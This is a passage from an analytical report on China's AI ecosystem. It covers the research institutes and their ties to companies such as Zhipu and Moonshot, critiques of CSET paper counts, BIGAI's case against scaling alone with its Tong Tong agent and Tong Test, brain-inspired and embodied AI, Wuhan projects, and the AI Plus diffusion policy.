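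**Shanghai AI Laboratory.** LabIndex's *PJLab* says the Shanghai government established it in July 2020 with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the company SenseTime. The entry calls it both a new-type institution and a national laboratory, so the official categories can overlap. Its main output is the Intern family of open models. On 4 February 2026 it released the largest, Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model for scientific work. The laboratory also studies the risks of advanced models. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a guide to possible Chinese partners for foreign AI safety institutes, recommends it for technical research and evaluations.

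**Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences.** The institute dates from 1956 and worked on pattern recognition decades before "general AI" was a policy term. Tan Tieniu, a former director, lectured China's legislature on AI in 2018. The institute has a centre for brain-inspired intelligence and in 2021 released Zidong Taichu, a model that handles text, images and sound. Some of its researchers also run businesses. Wang Lei, for example, chairs the AI company Wenge.

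Reliable budgets for these institutions are hard to find. Estimates in the billions of yuan circulate for BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory without any stated basis and are best ignored. Headcounts are nearly as unreliable because many scientists hold two posts. Huang Tiejun led BAAI while he was vice dean of Peking University's AI institute, and Yang Yaodong worked at both BIGAI and the Peking University institute.

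### What a count of papers can show

The best attempt to measure what the institutes contribute is a 2023 study by Hannas, Chang and two colleagues at CSET. They examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 to find out whether Chinese claims to be working towards general AI were genuine.

The team first drew up a dozen categories of research they considered steps towards AGI, among them memory, reasoning, embodiment, artificial emotion and brain-like chips. They searched journal databases for matching terms in Chinese and English and found about 500 documents. They gave each paper two points if an expert approved it and up to one point each for the journal's standing, state funding, citations and downloads. Papers with three or more points counted as "interesting", and the team searched for other work by their authors, which added about 130 papers. After pruning they had 506. Further searches,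 including of conference papers and the institutes' websites, brought the total to 850.

More than 2,000 people wrote these papers, including 153 from Peking University, 152 from the Institute of Automation, 139 from Tsinghua and 104 from the Academy's university. BIGAI came ninth with 39, a fair number for an institute that opened halfway through the period. A year earlier, CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* had identified 20 organisations with an AGI focus. Seventeen of them appear in the new set, averaging 25 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions.

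The study shows convincingly that many Chinese scientists work on abilities that current AI lacks, and that a large share of them are in Beijing. It gives much weaker evidence that they intend to build AGI. A paper qualified if it dealt with one of the chosen problems, whether or not its authors cared about AGI. Only 61 papers discussed AGI in general without addressing a specific problem. The team deliberately left out thousands of papers on routine applications, so the total doesn't show what fraction of Chinese AI research concerns these abilities. The study also has no comparison country. The same search on American papers would surely return a long list, written by scientists working without a national programme.

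CSET's claim that five Beijing institutions account for 70% of the papers also needs correcting. The team added the five institutions' totals (587) and divided by the 850 papers, but a paper with authors from two of the institutions is counted in both totals. That must happen often, because scientists at the Institute of Automation also teach at the Academy's university, where their director headed the AI school. If 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, as CSET reports, that makes about 1,440 entries for 850 papers, or 1.7 institutions per paper. The five Beijing institutions have about 41% of those entries. Their share of the papers could be higher, but it is probably well below 70%.

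The count has another limitation, which matters more for judging who leads. The study did not focus on large language models, and it stopped at the end of 2022, just before companies took over building them. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023. Companies also publish less in journals than universities do, and none of the 12 most prolific institutions is a company.

### From Tsinghua to Zhipu and Moonshot

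Some of those companies came out of the institutes. The clearest case is Zhipu, which Tsinghua researchers founded in 2019 based on work from the laboratory of Tang Jie, a computer science professor there. Tang then led the Wudao project at BAAI while the company was still small.

The researchers also brought Zhipu a method for training language models. In 2021 Tang and six co-authors from Tsinghua, BAAI and elsewhere published GLM, which trains a model by deleting stretches of text and having it fill them in one piece at a time. Earlier models were mostly good at either understanding a passage or continuing it, and GLM was meant to train one model to do both. Zhipu still uses the name GLM for its models.

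One of Tang's co-authors was Yang Zhilin, who had studied under Tang as an undergraduate, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to Tsinghua to teach. Yang founded Moonshot in 2023. The author list of the first GLM paper therefore includes the leading figures of two of the four companies that now make China's strongest models. Both appeared on stage on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua and the newly listed Zhipu co-hosted, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

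The other two companies began outside the research institutes. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose founder had bought thousands of graphics chips for trading. Alibaba built its Qwen models inside its cloud business. Like other AI companies, both hire heavily from Chinese universities.

People also move from companies to the research institutions. Tang Xiao'ou, the first director of the Shanghai laboratory, had founded SenseTime. The present director, Zhou Bowen, worked at IBM and the online retailer JD.com. Zhou's faculty page at Tsinghua University lists work that includes the laboratory's models and safety reports. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, came from the video company Kuaishou. State policy encourages movement between research institutions and companies. The 2019 guidelines let scientists at new-type institutions profit from their inventions, and the new five-year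 plan promises better terms for researchers who take leave to start a business or hold two paid jobs.

The institutes do not deserve credit for everything their former members do. Yang earned a doctorate in the United States, and Yang's best-known papers from before Moonshot came from work with Google researchers. Tsinghua and BAAI provided a place where, between 2019 and 2022, a few dozen people learned to train very large models without paying for it themselves. That skill was scarce when ChatGPT appeared and investors came looking for it.

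### Models and compute in 2026

In 2021 BAAI had China's largest model. As of December 2026, the top four developers are all companies, and the research institutes' best models have narrower purposes.

Intern-S1-Pro is the closest thing to a rival. It has about a trillion parameters, as does Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but both models use only a fraction of them at a time. Intern-S1-Pro consists of 512 "experts", sections that specialise in different material, and uses only eight at once, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). Those eight have about 22 billion parameters, compared with about 32 billion active in Kimi K2.5.

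The active parameters largely determine how much compute training takes. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Epoch AI estimated that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A model with 22 billion active parameters would have to train on about 44 trillion tokens to use as much. A laboratory building a model for scientists is unlikely to have used that much computation, so the headline figure of a trillion parameters probably makes the model seem more impressive than it is.

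The Shanghai laboratory also depends on company work. According to its documentation, it built the language part of Intern-S1, the previous model in the series (July 2025), on Alibaba's Qwen3. This was sensible because Qwen3 was strong and free to download, and the laboratory could spend its compute on science instead of repeating Alibaba's training. In 2021, by contrast, companies drew on models and methods from the institutes.

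Chinese institutes and companies are all short of compute. At the January summit Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Qwen, estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. American export rules restrict both institutes and companies. Washington added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025 and BAAI two months later, which bars American suppliers from selling to them without a licence. Companies can pay for chips with money from customers and shareholders, while an institute has to win funding from a city or ministry that also has universities, hospitals and data centres to support.

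The institutes led China's work on large models until about 2022, but no longer do. The idea that they lead is more plausible in other areas of general AI research. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, told the same summit that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. He said they can reproduce a method within months once somebody has shown that it works, but few will take on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible. He blamed both the business environment and the culture. The people publishing on memory and continuous learning, two of CSET's categories, were mostly in universities and institutes. Beijing offers its ten institutions long-term funding and distant milestones, which are meant for this kind of work, and BAAI has used its freedom to leave chatbots to the companies.

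## Chinese routes to general intelligence beyond larger language models

Most AI companies, in China and elsewhere, pursue general intelligence by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more compute. Performance has risen fairly predictably with scale, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Many of the scientists who run China's AI institutes accept this pattern but doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. They are working on agents with values of their own, systems modelled on the brain, and machines that learn through a body.

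### The argument against scaling alone

BIGAI, the Beijing institute that has chosen not to build very large language models, has published the fullest version of the doubt. In numbered steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Language models learn from text and do not act in a world.
2. General intelligence needs an understanding of causes and of other people, and an agent gains that understanding by acting.
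3. General intelligence needs goals and values of the agent's own, so that it can set itself new tasks.
4. A language model will therefore not become generally intelligent simply by growing.

The claims about text and acting together lead to the conclusion without the claim about goals. The claim about goals also leads to it on its own, provided that making a model larger does not give it goals. A defender of scaling has to answer both arguments.

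*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) uses the example of a cup to explain why a learner needs to act. A cup is small, round and hollow, but so are a bowl and a dustbin, and some cups have no handle. A baby learns the difference by handling cups, feeling their weight and the heat of the drink, and no longer being thirsty afterwards. Ma and colleagues think a learner with only pictures and sentences misses most of this.

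For goals, they ask how many tasks a system must perform to count as general. They argue that if N tasks are too few, N + 1 cannot be enough either, so a general agent must be able to take on unlimited tasks, including ones it thinks of itself. The argument has the same weakness as the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap, since heaps exist even though no single grain turns a pile into one.

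Other Chinese scientists have milder objections. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, collected their public statements.

| Scientist | Post | Objection to scaling alone | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Founder of Zhipu | Scaling has a long way to run but does not guarantee general AI | A body, and ideas from the brain |
| Zhang Yaqin | Dean of a Tsinghua AI institute | Low efficiency; no true understanding of the physical world | Physical laws and structured knowledge |
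| Huang Tiejun | Founder of BAAI | Training data are static | Live sensory data, embodiment, brain emulation |
| Xu Bo and Pu Muming | Heads of two Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes | Artificial networks lack the brain's varied cells and structure | Learning rules closer to those of neurons |
| Zeng Yi | Heads a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Institute of Automation | Only a system that mirrors the brain can be truly intelligent | Networks that communicate in pulses |
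| Zhu Songchun | Director of BIGAI | Large models have no cognitive architecture and weak causal reasoning | Agents driven by values |

Only Zhu Songchun and Zeng explicitly reject the large-model route. Zhu compares China's achievements in large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Tang, whose company sells large models, argues only that they need to be supplemented.

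Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese papers that discuss general AI together with language models. They found 78, dropped 15 as off topic, and picked out 24 that address weaknesses of language models. An expert chose the 24 as examples, so they are not evidence of how common the doubts are. Several simply try to improve language models. Tang and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, co-authored one of these, on steering the text a model generates.

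Hannas and colleagues conclude from this evidence that the United States has a "monoculture" of language models, while China backs several routes and may gain an advantage by doing so. They compare this with China's early bet on solar panels. But solar panels already worked when China began to make them cheaply, and nobody knows yet whether any of these routes will lead to general intelligence. China's resources are also less spread out than their account suggests. An earlier CSET survey, from 2022, described compute-heavy methods as the main focus of money and attention in China as well as worldwide.

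### "Small data, big task"

BIGAI's programme began in California, while Zhu Songchun was still at UCLA. *Dark, Beyond Deep*, by Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020), set it out, with eleven of the twelve authors at UCLA and the other at MIT. They objected to "big data for small tasks", meaning training a system on huge numbers of labelled examples to do one narrow job, such as naming the objects in a photograph. They wanted a single system that could do many jobs after seeing few examples.

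Their explanation of how this could work starts from a picture of a kitchen. A person who looks at it knows that water is about to come out of the kettle. Someone has stood the ketchup bottle on its cap, and the viewer understands that this is to let gravity bring the sauce down. A dog appears to float, so there must be a glass table under it. None of these facts is in the pixels. Zhu and colleagues call such hidden facts the "dark matter" of vision and sort them into five domains:

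- *Functionality* is what a thing is for, such as a kettle for pouring.
- *Physics* covers what holds things up and what makes them fall.
- *Intent* is what a person is trying to do.
- *Causality* is which event brings about which other event.
- *Utility* is what people prefer, and so which of several actions they will choose.

Knowledge of this kind saves data because it applies to many cases. A system with the general rule that unsupported things fall doesn't have to learn it separately for dogs, cups and ladders. Some later work by the same group supports the idea on a small scale. A 2024 paper in *Science Advances* by Zhang Chi, Zhu Yixin and Zhu Songchun reports human-level performance at learning a concept from a few examples.

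However, the 2020 criticism does not fit language models well. Developers train them on trillions of words for what looks like one small task, predicting the next word, but the resulting models can do thousands of tasks. The criticism still applies to their efficiency, since children learn from far fewer words.

### Tong Tong and the value function

*Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu's abstract for a talk at the leading machine-learning conference ICLR, presents BIGAI's prototype agent, Tong Tong. She is a simulated little girl who lives and learns in computer-generated rooms with realistic physics. Zhu describes any such agent by three components: a cognitive architecture (C), a set of functions that represent its skills (U), and a set of functions that represent its values (V). Different AGI systems are different points in one (C, U, V) space.

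*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), in which Zhu and BIGAI colleagues introduced their test of general ability, uses a hungry monkey under a banana tree to illustrate how behaviour begins with values. Hunger, a value, gives the monkey the task of getting the bananas. Causal knowledge rules out jumping two metres into the air to reach them, so the monkey climbs the tree. A language model, by contrast, produces output only when prompted.

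"Value" also has a technical meaning in machine learning, where it is the total reward that a system can expect from a given situation while it pursues a fixed goal. Peng and colleagues mean something broader, a standing preference that applies whatever the current goal is, such as preferring tidiness to mess. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a paper on household agents, has a formula for preferences of this kind. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes an agent's character by seven weights, one for each value, and scores a course of action by its total value gain:

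ΔV = sum over all steps of (w₁ × gain in value 1 + … + w₇ × gain in value 7)

Suppose an agent finds a cup at the edge of a table and a coffee spill in the middle, and has time to deal with only one. The numbers here are invented. Moving the cup adds 0.5 to safety in the home and 0.1 to enrichment, the paper's term for the satisfaction of doing chores properly. Wiping the spill adds 0.2 to safety and 0.5 to enrichment. An agent that weights safety at 0.6 and enrichment at 0.2 scores moving the cup at 0.32 and wiping the spill at 0.22, so it moves the cup. With the two weights swapped, the scores are 0.16 and 0.34, so it wipes the spill.

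The seven values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. The paper leaves out power, tradition and universalism on the grounds that they have no natural place in the daily life of one agent at home. However, an agent meant to be general would presumably need universalism, which is Schwartz's term for care for everybody.

BIGAI measures Tong Tong's progress by comparing her to a child of a given age, but its figures differ. Zhu's 2025 conference abstract puts her at the level of a three- or four-year-old. Global Times (2025), a Party-run newspaper, covered the launch of Tong Tong 2.0 that March and gave her age as five or six, up from two or three at her debut in 2024. A delay in publishing the abstract or a different scoring method might explain the difference.

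### The Tong Test, with one task worked through

The Tong Test takes its name from the Chinese character 通, "general". Peng and colleagues designed it for agents in a simulated world that contains both objects and people, and they define a task as a pair:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

Each φ is a set of situations, and a situation s belongs to the set if it passes a list of checks:

φ = { s | f₁(s) = t₁, f₂(s) = t₂, …, f_k(s) = t_k }

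Here f₁ to f_k measure features of the world, such as the distance between two objects, and t₁ to t_k are the values those features must have. The definition uses sets because a world never returns to exactly the same state. Features that change over time, like how full a cup is, are called "fluents", and all possible combinations of their values make up the fluent space. A task is a move from one region of that space to another.

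Cleaning a messy table is one of Peng and colleagues' own examples. The particular features below are invented to show how the definition applies to it:

| Feature | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty plates on the table | 3 | 0 |
| Spilled coffee, square centimetres | 200 | 0 |
| Cup standing safely away from the edge | No | Yes |

The platform picks the objects and their positions, builds the room in three dimensions and puts the agent in it. Nobody tells the agent to clean, so if it starts to, that counts as evidence about its values. The agent then has to break the job into parts, carry the plates without dropping them, and stop when the three features match the target. The plates can end up anywhere in the sink, because no check concerns the sink.

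The test also represents what a person believes about the room as a set of probabilities. Someone who left before the agent moved the cup will still believe that it is at the edge. Telling that person about the move would be a social task, since it changes a belief without moving the cup.

The score covers five abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning) as well as values. Each of the six has five levels, and the levels for values rise from survival needs through emotional and social values to group values. Peng and colleagues suggest that cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning. An agent that succeeds has reached at least those levels, but other tasks are needed to score its language and learning. A failure is harder to interpret because a shortfall in any of the four could have caused it.

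Peng and colleagues concede that nobody can run infinitely many tasks, so an examiner would use a finite sample. That is sensible, but a finite sample can't check the unlimited ability that BIGAI makes a condition of AGI. The NESS (2023), the blog of an American sceptics' society, objected that the paper proposes features of AGI without quite laying out an operational test. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Mindplex, for its article *The Tong test for AGI*, that standard environments are useful for trying out unfinished systems but are not "definitive measurement devices". The agent's announced age is also weak evidence until outsiders repeat the measurement, because BIGAI both designed the test and built the agent.

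### Brain-inspired AI

The brain-inspired route is older than the state's interest in AGI. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) reports that the government approved a 15-year China Brain Project in March 2016, and that the 2017 AI plan uses the word "brain" 27 times. The programme has three branches: brain-inspired AI, which turns descriptions of brain processes into algorithms; connectomics, which maps the brain's wiring; and brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from living brains.

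Hannas and Chang found 30 institutes for which one of these branches was the main business. One brain-science park in Shanghai had a budget of $1.5 billion, with $2.85 billion more promised in 2020. They also reported a survey in which 74% of Chinese AI scientists, and 83% of specialists in brain-inspired AI, expected that approach to lead to general AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, and specialists have an incentive to believe in their own field. Not all of the money goes towards AGI, because brain research is also medical research.

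Zeng Yi's team works on spiking neural networks. In an ordinary artificial network, each unit passes on a number at every step. A spiking unit collects input until it reaches a threshold and then sends a pulse, so the timing of pulses carries information and a silent unit uses little energy. In one paper that Hannas and colleagues chose, Zeng's team used such networks to improve cooperation among several agents by having each agent model the others' beliefs. In another, Zhang Tielin and Xu Bo reduced "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of an old skill when a network learns a new one, while using little computation.

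Each of these papers addresses one weakness, and none describes a system with broad abilities. Ideas from brain research have been useful before, though. Deep reinforcement learning, which combines layered networks loosely modelled on the visual system with learning from reward, produced the Go program AlphaGo. Developers of large models have since adopted learning from reward. Brain research may therefore help large models rather than replace them.

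### Robots and other bodies

Beijing's Haidian district, home to more than 1,300 AI companies, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI in April 2024 that includes humanoid robots. The city's robotics centre has since built several. *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) describes the latest, Tien Kung 3.0, released on 10 February. It can keep its balance on rough ground and get over obstacles. The centre calls it the first full-size humanoid that controls its whole body at speed while responding to touch. Its demonstrations took place in simulated industrial settings.

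A robot can move well without understanding the room it is in. The software that decides what a robot should do next is also advancing, but from a lower base. At a forum in Beijing in March 2026, Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor who founded the company Shengshu, showed how a world model helps robots play board games and fold clothes. He said the amount and quality of data were still the bottleneck.

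Zhu Jun's way around the bottleneck looks a lot like scaling. Shengshu trains its model on large amounts of unlabelled data, starting with internet video, and then refines it with a small number of carefully labelled examples, much as language-model developers do. BIGAI rejects this method, although it would want the kind of bodies Shengshu is building.

### Wuhan

The most ambitious claim about learning from real settings is that Wuhan, a city in central China with several universities and many factories, is a test bed for a form of AGI that grows by interacting with a whole city. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) bases this claim on two projects.

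The older one dates from May 2021, when the Institute of Automation, Huawei and the city's East Lake development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" for industry and science. It centres on the institute's Zidong Taichu model, whose version 3.0 has a claimed 100 billion parameters. The computing centre that hosts it grew from 100 to 400 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) by September 2024. By then it reportedly served 300 companies and had helped to develop more than 200 applications. Wuhan counted 995 AI companies in 2023.

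Four hundred petaflops is modest by the standards of the leading models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train:

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 1.45 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 168 days

The centre would have to run at its full rated speed for more than five months and turn away its other customers. Hannas and colleagues cite a projection that all the city's computing networks together would reach 30 exaflops in 2025, 75 times the centre's speed, but that figure combines many centres with different owners and uses.

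The second project is a "large-scale social simulator". Peking University's Wuhan institute, where Zhu Songchun is chief scientist, released version 1.0 in October 2024. Chen Shuo, who heads a BIGAI laboratory, said in March 2025 that it simulates a society of millions of people, each of whom has values and interacts with others. Officials can test a policy in the simulation and watch its long-term effects before adopting it. Zhu said its uses include managing very large cities and monitoring population flows. Hannas and colleagues see the simulator as a tool of social control, and these stated uses give them reason to think so.

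The developers have much less evidence that an AI is learning from Wuhan. Three hundred companies use a computing centre, which shows that businesses want AI services. To show learning from a real setting, the developers would need a model that improved at tasks outside Wuhan's data because of what it did in the city, and Hannas and colleagues report no such result. The social simulator's agents also act in a model of Wuhan rather than the city itself. So far, the project has mostly consisted of the spread of AI into industry, which any large city might support, and social-science software from which the developers hope AGI will emerge.

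### Text without action

Ma and colleagues fairly described the GPT-4 of early 2023 as a system that learned from a body of text and then answered questions, but that description no longer fits the best models. Developers now train them further by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and the models run programs, read the error messages and try again. These actions have consequences, although they happen inside a computer.

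Large models also learn from more than text. Tsinghua University's *Cosmos 3* (2026), the notice of a talk on a family of world models from the American chip company Nvidia, describes a single design that handles language, images, video, sound and sequences of robot actions. Large models can therefore act, but few of them do so with a body, and a model trained on recordings of other robots' actions still learns mostly by observation.

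### Causes and other people

The 2023 evidence that GPT-4 reasoned poorly was strong at the time. Ma and colleagues gave it a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad and judged its proof completely wrong. They also cited a study in which it solved barely 20% of the mathematics problems from India's hardest engineering entrance exam. They attributed its better results to cramming, since it did well in subjects that rely on memory.

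That evidence is out of date. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. The models could not have memorized a proof, because none existed. Their success refutes the claim that large models cannot reason, but it doesn't show that text alone was enough, because they also learned from far more than text.

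Mathematics is a poor test of causal understanding, however, because a proof involves no physical events. To test it, Ma and colleagues rely on an experiment that the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel devised for young children. Children place objects on a machine that lights up only for certain ones, called blickets, and work out which those are. Children who choose informative combinations do best. In a computer version, where objects were chosen from a menu, language-model methods did worse than a crude search. Ma and colleagues suggested that this was because the internet contains too little about blickets for a model to copy.

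Debugging software has the same structure, because a programmer changes one thing, runs the program and checks the result. AI agents now do this for hours at a time, on programs written after their training ended. This is good evidence that they can learn causes by experiment in at least one kind of environment.

Social understanding is harder to judge. Ma and colleagues reproduced a test in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A, apparently because it had matched the story to a more famous one in which Natalie leaves. Current models get such puzzles right more often, but their training data now contain many discussions of them, which is the contamination that Ma and colleagues warned about. The Tong Test addresses this problem well by building a new scene each time.

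The premise holds up best for physical understanding. A robot that folds clothes at a demonstration is far from able to handle the household BIGAI imagines, where the agent finds a crying baby on the floor and a banknote beside a spilled coffee. But robots may lag for several reasons, including weak hands, costly hardware and the shortage of data that Zhu Jun described, and only some of these concern how the software learns.

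### Goals and values

People still choose most of the goals. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but under human supervision. Models may be weak at judging which work is worth doing. In a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published that August, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time about which of two safety proposals was better, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored near chance.

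Whether general intelligence needs goals of its own is less clear. An assistant that matched people across cognitive tasks but waited for instructions would still meet the usual definition of AGI. If BIGAI defines AGI more strictly, scaling fails to meet that definition, but supporters of scaling may never have wanted to meet it. An agent with its own goals is also harder to control, and Peng and colleagues themselves want a separate system to restrain it.

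Language models also come closer to having values than the premise allows. Peng and colleagues accept that an agent can acquire values implicitly, by learning from people's preferences. Chatbot companies train models this way, using people's ratings of their answers. The models develop tendencies that hold across tasks, such as refusing to help with a poisoning. The Tong Test could show whether those tendencies would lead a model to move a cup from the edge of a table without being asked.

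### Does success with text show understanding?

BIGAI's supporters respond to the results in mathematics and research by arguing that a system can manipulate symbols perfectly without connecting them to anything. Ma and colleagues base this argument on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a brain kept alive in a vat while a computer feeds it the sensations of an ordinary life. The brain can talk fluently about vats, but Putnam argued that its word "vat" does not refer to real vats because it has never perceived one. On this view, a language model could prove theorems about the flow of water and still not know what water is.

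The reply is right that test scores alone can't prove grounded understanding, but Ma and colleagues' own illustration is weaker. They had two copies of GPT-4 chat after the opening remark "It is hot today", and soon the copies were only thanking each other. The team took this as a sign that ungrounded dialogue keeps repeating itself, but two people with nothing to do might also end up thanking each other.

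Putnam's story also proves less than BIGAI needs. Putnam was asking what the brain's words refer to, and the brain in his story is as intelligent as any other. If it can reason, plan and learn, its lack of contact with real vats has not made it less intelligent. Tong Tong is in the same position, since every cup she has held was computer-generated. BIGAI must think that acting in a simulated world can be enough, so it is hard to see why acting in a world of programs and error messages should not count at all.

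The disagreement can be tested if "grounded understanding" means the ability to cope with new physical and social situations. BIGAI's platform already has an adapter that supplies missing abilities from built-in software, so a language model could take the Tong Test by using that software to see and handle objects. If Tong Tong beat a leading large model at unassigned tasks in rooms new to both, BIGAI would have its best evidence yet against relying on scaling alone.

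## AI Plus and the wide application of AI

AI Plus, the government's largest AI programme, aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, starting with systems that already exist. It will go ahead whichever route to general intelligence proves best. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (2025), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects it to be the Party's biggest push in the coming years to mobilise money, chips and skilled people for AI.

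Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use, as distinct from its invention. It concerns how many people and firms use a system, regardless of what it can do. Face recognition, a form of narrow AI, has diffused to station gates all over China, while a general-purpose model that never leaves the laboratory has not diffused.

China's earlier campaigns mostly spread single-task systems. After the 2017 plan, for example, a district police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people across security cameras. AI Plus adds general-purpose models and agents. Agents are programs, usually built on a large model, that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies, calls for three to five general-purpose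 large models in deep use in manufacturing by 2027, as well as small models tailored to niche industrial settings.

### The August 2025 Opinions

The programme's founding document is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the Opinions. It covers six fields.

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
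| Science and technology | Large models for science, shared research data, AI in biomanufacturing and 6G |
| Industry | AI in design, testing and production; smart farm machinery; AI in finance, law and logistics |
| Consumption | Connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home devices |
| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, help with elder care, assessments of the risk to jobs |
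| Governance | Government paperwork, disaster warning, public security, pollution monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology and help for poorer countries to build up AI |

The list is broad enough to include research methods in philosophy. Its last field is not part of the economy, so it is hard to say what share of the six fields uses AI.

The State Council's goals for 2027 are for AI to be broadly and deeply integrated with the six fields and for the penetration rate of "new generation" smart devices and agents to exceed 70%. By 2030 that rate should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. The 2035 goal, which has no numerical target, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society.

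### The levers

The Opinions contain no budget. Sheehan compares policies of this type to a call and response, in which the leadership announces a priority and officials, investors and universities compete to act on it. But the State Council does tell them which tools to use.

One is government purchasing. Charles Sun of Yale, in DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, describes a Finance Ministry proposal to take 20% off the price of domestic products when public buyers compare bids. A Chinese system offered at 110 yuan would count as 88 yuan and beat a foreign one offered at 100 yuan. Sun adds that public contracts have in effect required compatibility with Chinese chips, which is why Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's and Cambricon's.

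Pilot bases are sites where firms can test AI under working conditions before they commit to it. China has set up more than 30 national ones, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). In the eastern city of Jinan, Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software, covering product design, production control and business management. The company plans 20 demonstration projects that other firms can copy. If the bases work, factories will avoid the expense of repeating one another's mistakes.

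On data, the State Council wants to adapt copyright rules to AI and release publicly funded copyrighted work. Sheehan thinks this could have a large effect at little cost to the government, because judges may take it as a hint to let companies train models on copyrighted material. The National Data Administration has since worked with 106 organisations leading the building of industry datasets and another 140 pilot organisations, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

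Much of the support for compute comes from city vouchers, which typically cover 30% to 60% of rental costs. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (American Affairs, 2026) reports that the usual maximum is $140,000 to $200,000 per voucher, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Beijing refunds 40% of the cost of compute on Chinese chips and 30% on foreign chips, so its vouchers also help domestic chipmakers.

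The State Council also asks for systems that tolerate failure in AI projects. Managers at state firms may be penalized for losing public money on a failed experiment, which gives them a reason not to try. etnet's *中辦、國辦* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Party and State Council encouraged state firms to set up research reserves exempt from the usual test of whether state assets have kept their value. Sheehan calls this side of AI Plus "policy as permission", and it may be the government's cheapest way to promote the use of AI.

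### From a percentage to a robot factory

The State Council counts intelligent robots among the smart devices in its 70% target. The Party and the State Council confirmed this in October 2026 by listing humanoid robots alongside connected cars and AI phones, according to National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026).

MIIT set specific tasks for reaching the percentage. Its main targets for manufacturing include 1,000 industrial agents and 500 typical uses of AI by 2027, but not a penetration rate for devices. For humanoid robots, it calls for pilot bases, training grounds and model production lines, and gives priority to their use in factories.

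Shenzhen, the southern city known for electronics, aims for over 90% adoption of smart devices and agents by 2028, two years before the national deadline. 王 (2026) reported this target, from the city's September 2026 plan, in *深圳新目标！到2028年AI核心产业规模超3000亿元*. A separate plan for robots, which the city revised in June, has a more practical goal of at least 50 uses by 2027, each on the scale of a billion yuan. 王's report on that plan lists government services, factories, schools and hospitals among the places the city will open to robots, with support for first-time use.

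UBTech, a Shenzhen robot maker, opened a factory in September in Liuzhou, in the neighbouring region of Guangxi. Robots there stack boxes and feed parts to the production line, which completes a humanoid every ten minutes, according to HK01's *優必選工廠每10分鐘落線一台機械人 深圳衝刺｢人形機械人｣第一城* (2026). The company plans to make more than 10,000 a year. At that rate, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or a little over 200 eight-hour shifts, so the line could produce far more if customers wanted them.

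Shenzhen published the first version of its robot plan in March 2025, five months before the Opinions. AI Plus therefore did not start this work, though it gave the city another reason to continue. Nobody can add up the results along this chain because UBTech counts robots, Shenzhen counts uses and the State Council measures a percentage.

Other provinces and cities base their targets on MIIT's figure of 1,000 "high-level" agents. Jiangsu promises about 100 by 2027. Shanghai promises more than 300 by 2028, along with 8,000 humanoid robots in factories, according to Securities Times' *事关智能制造，上海重大发布* (2026). Officials who have to meet these targets have an incentive to interpret "high-level" loosely.

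### What the 70% and 90% measure

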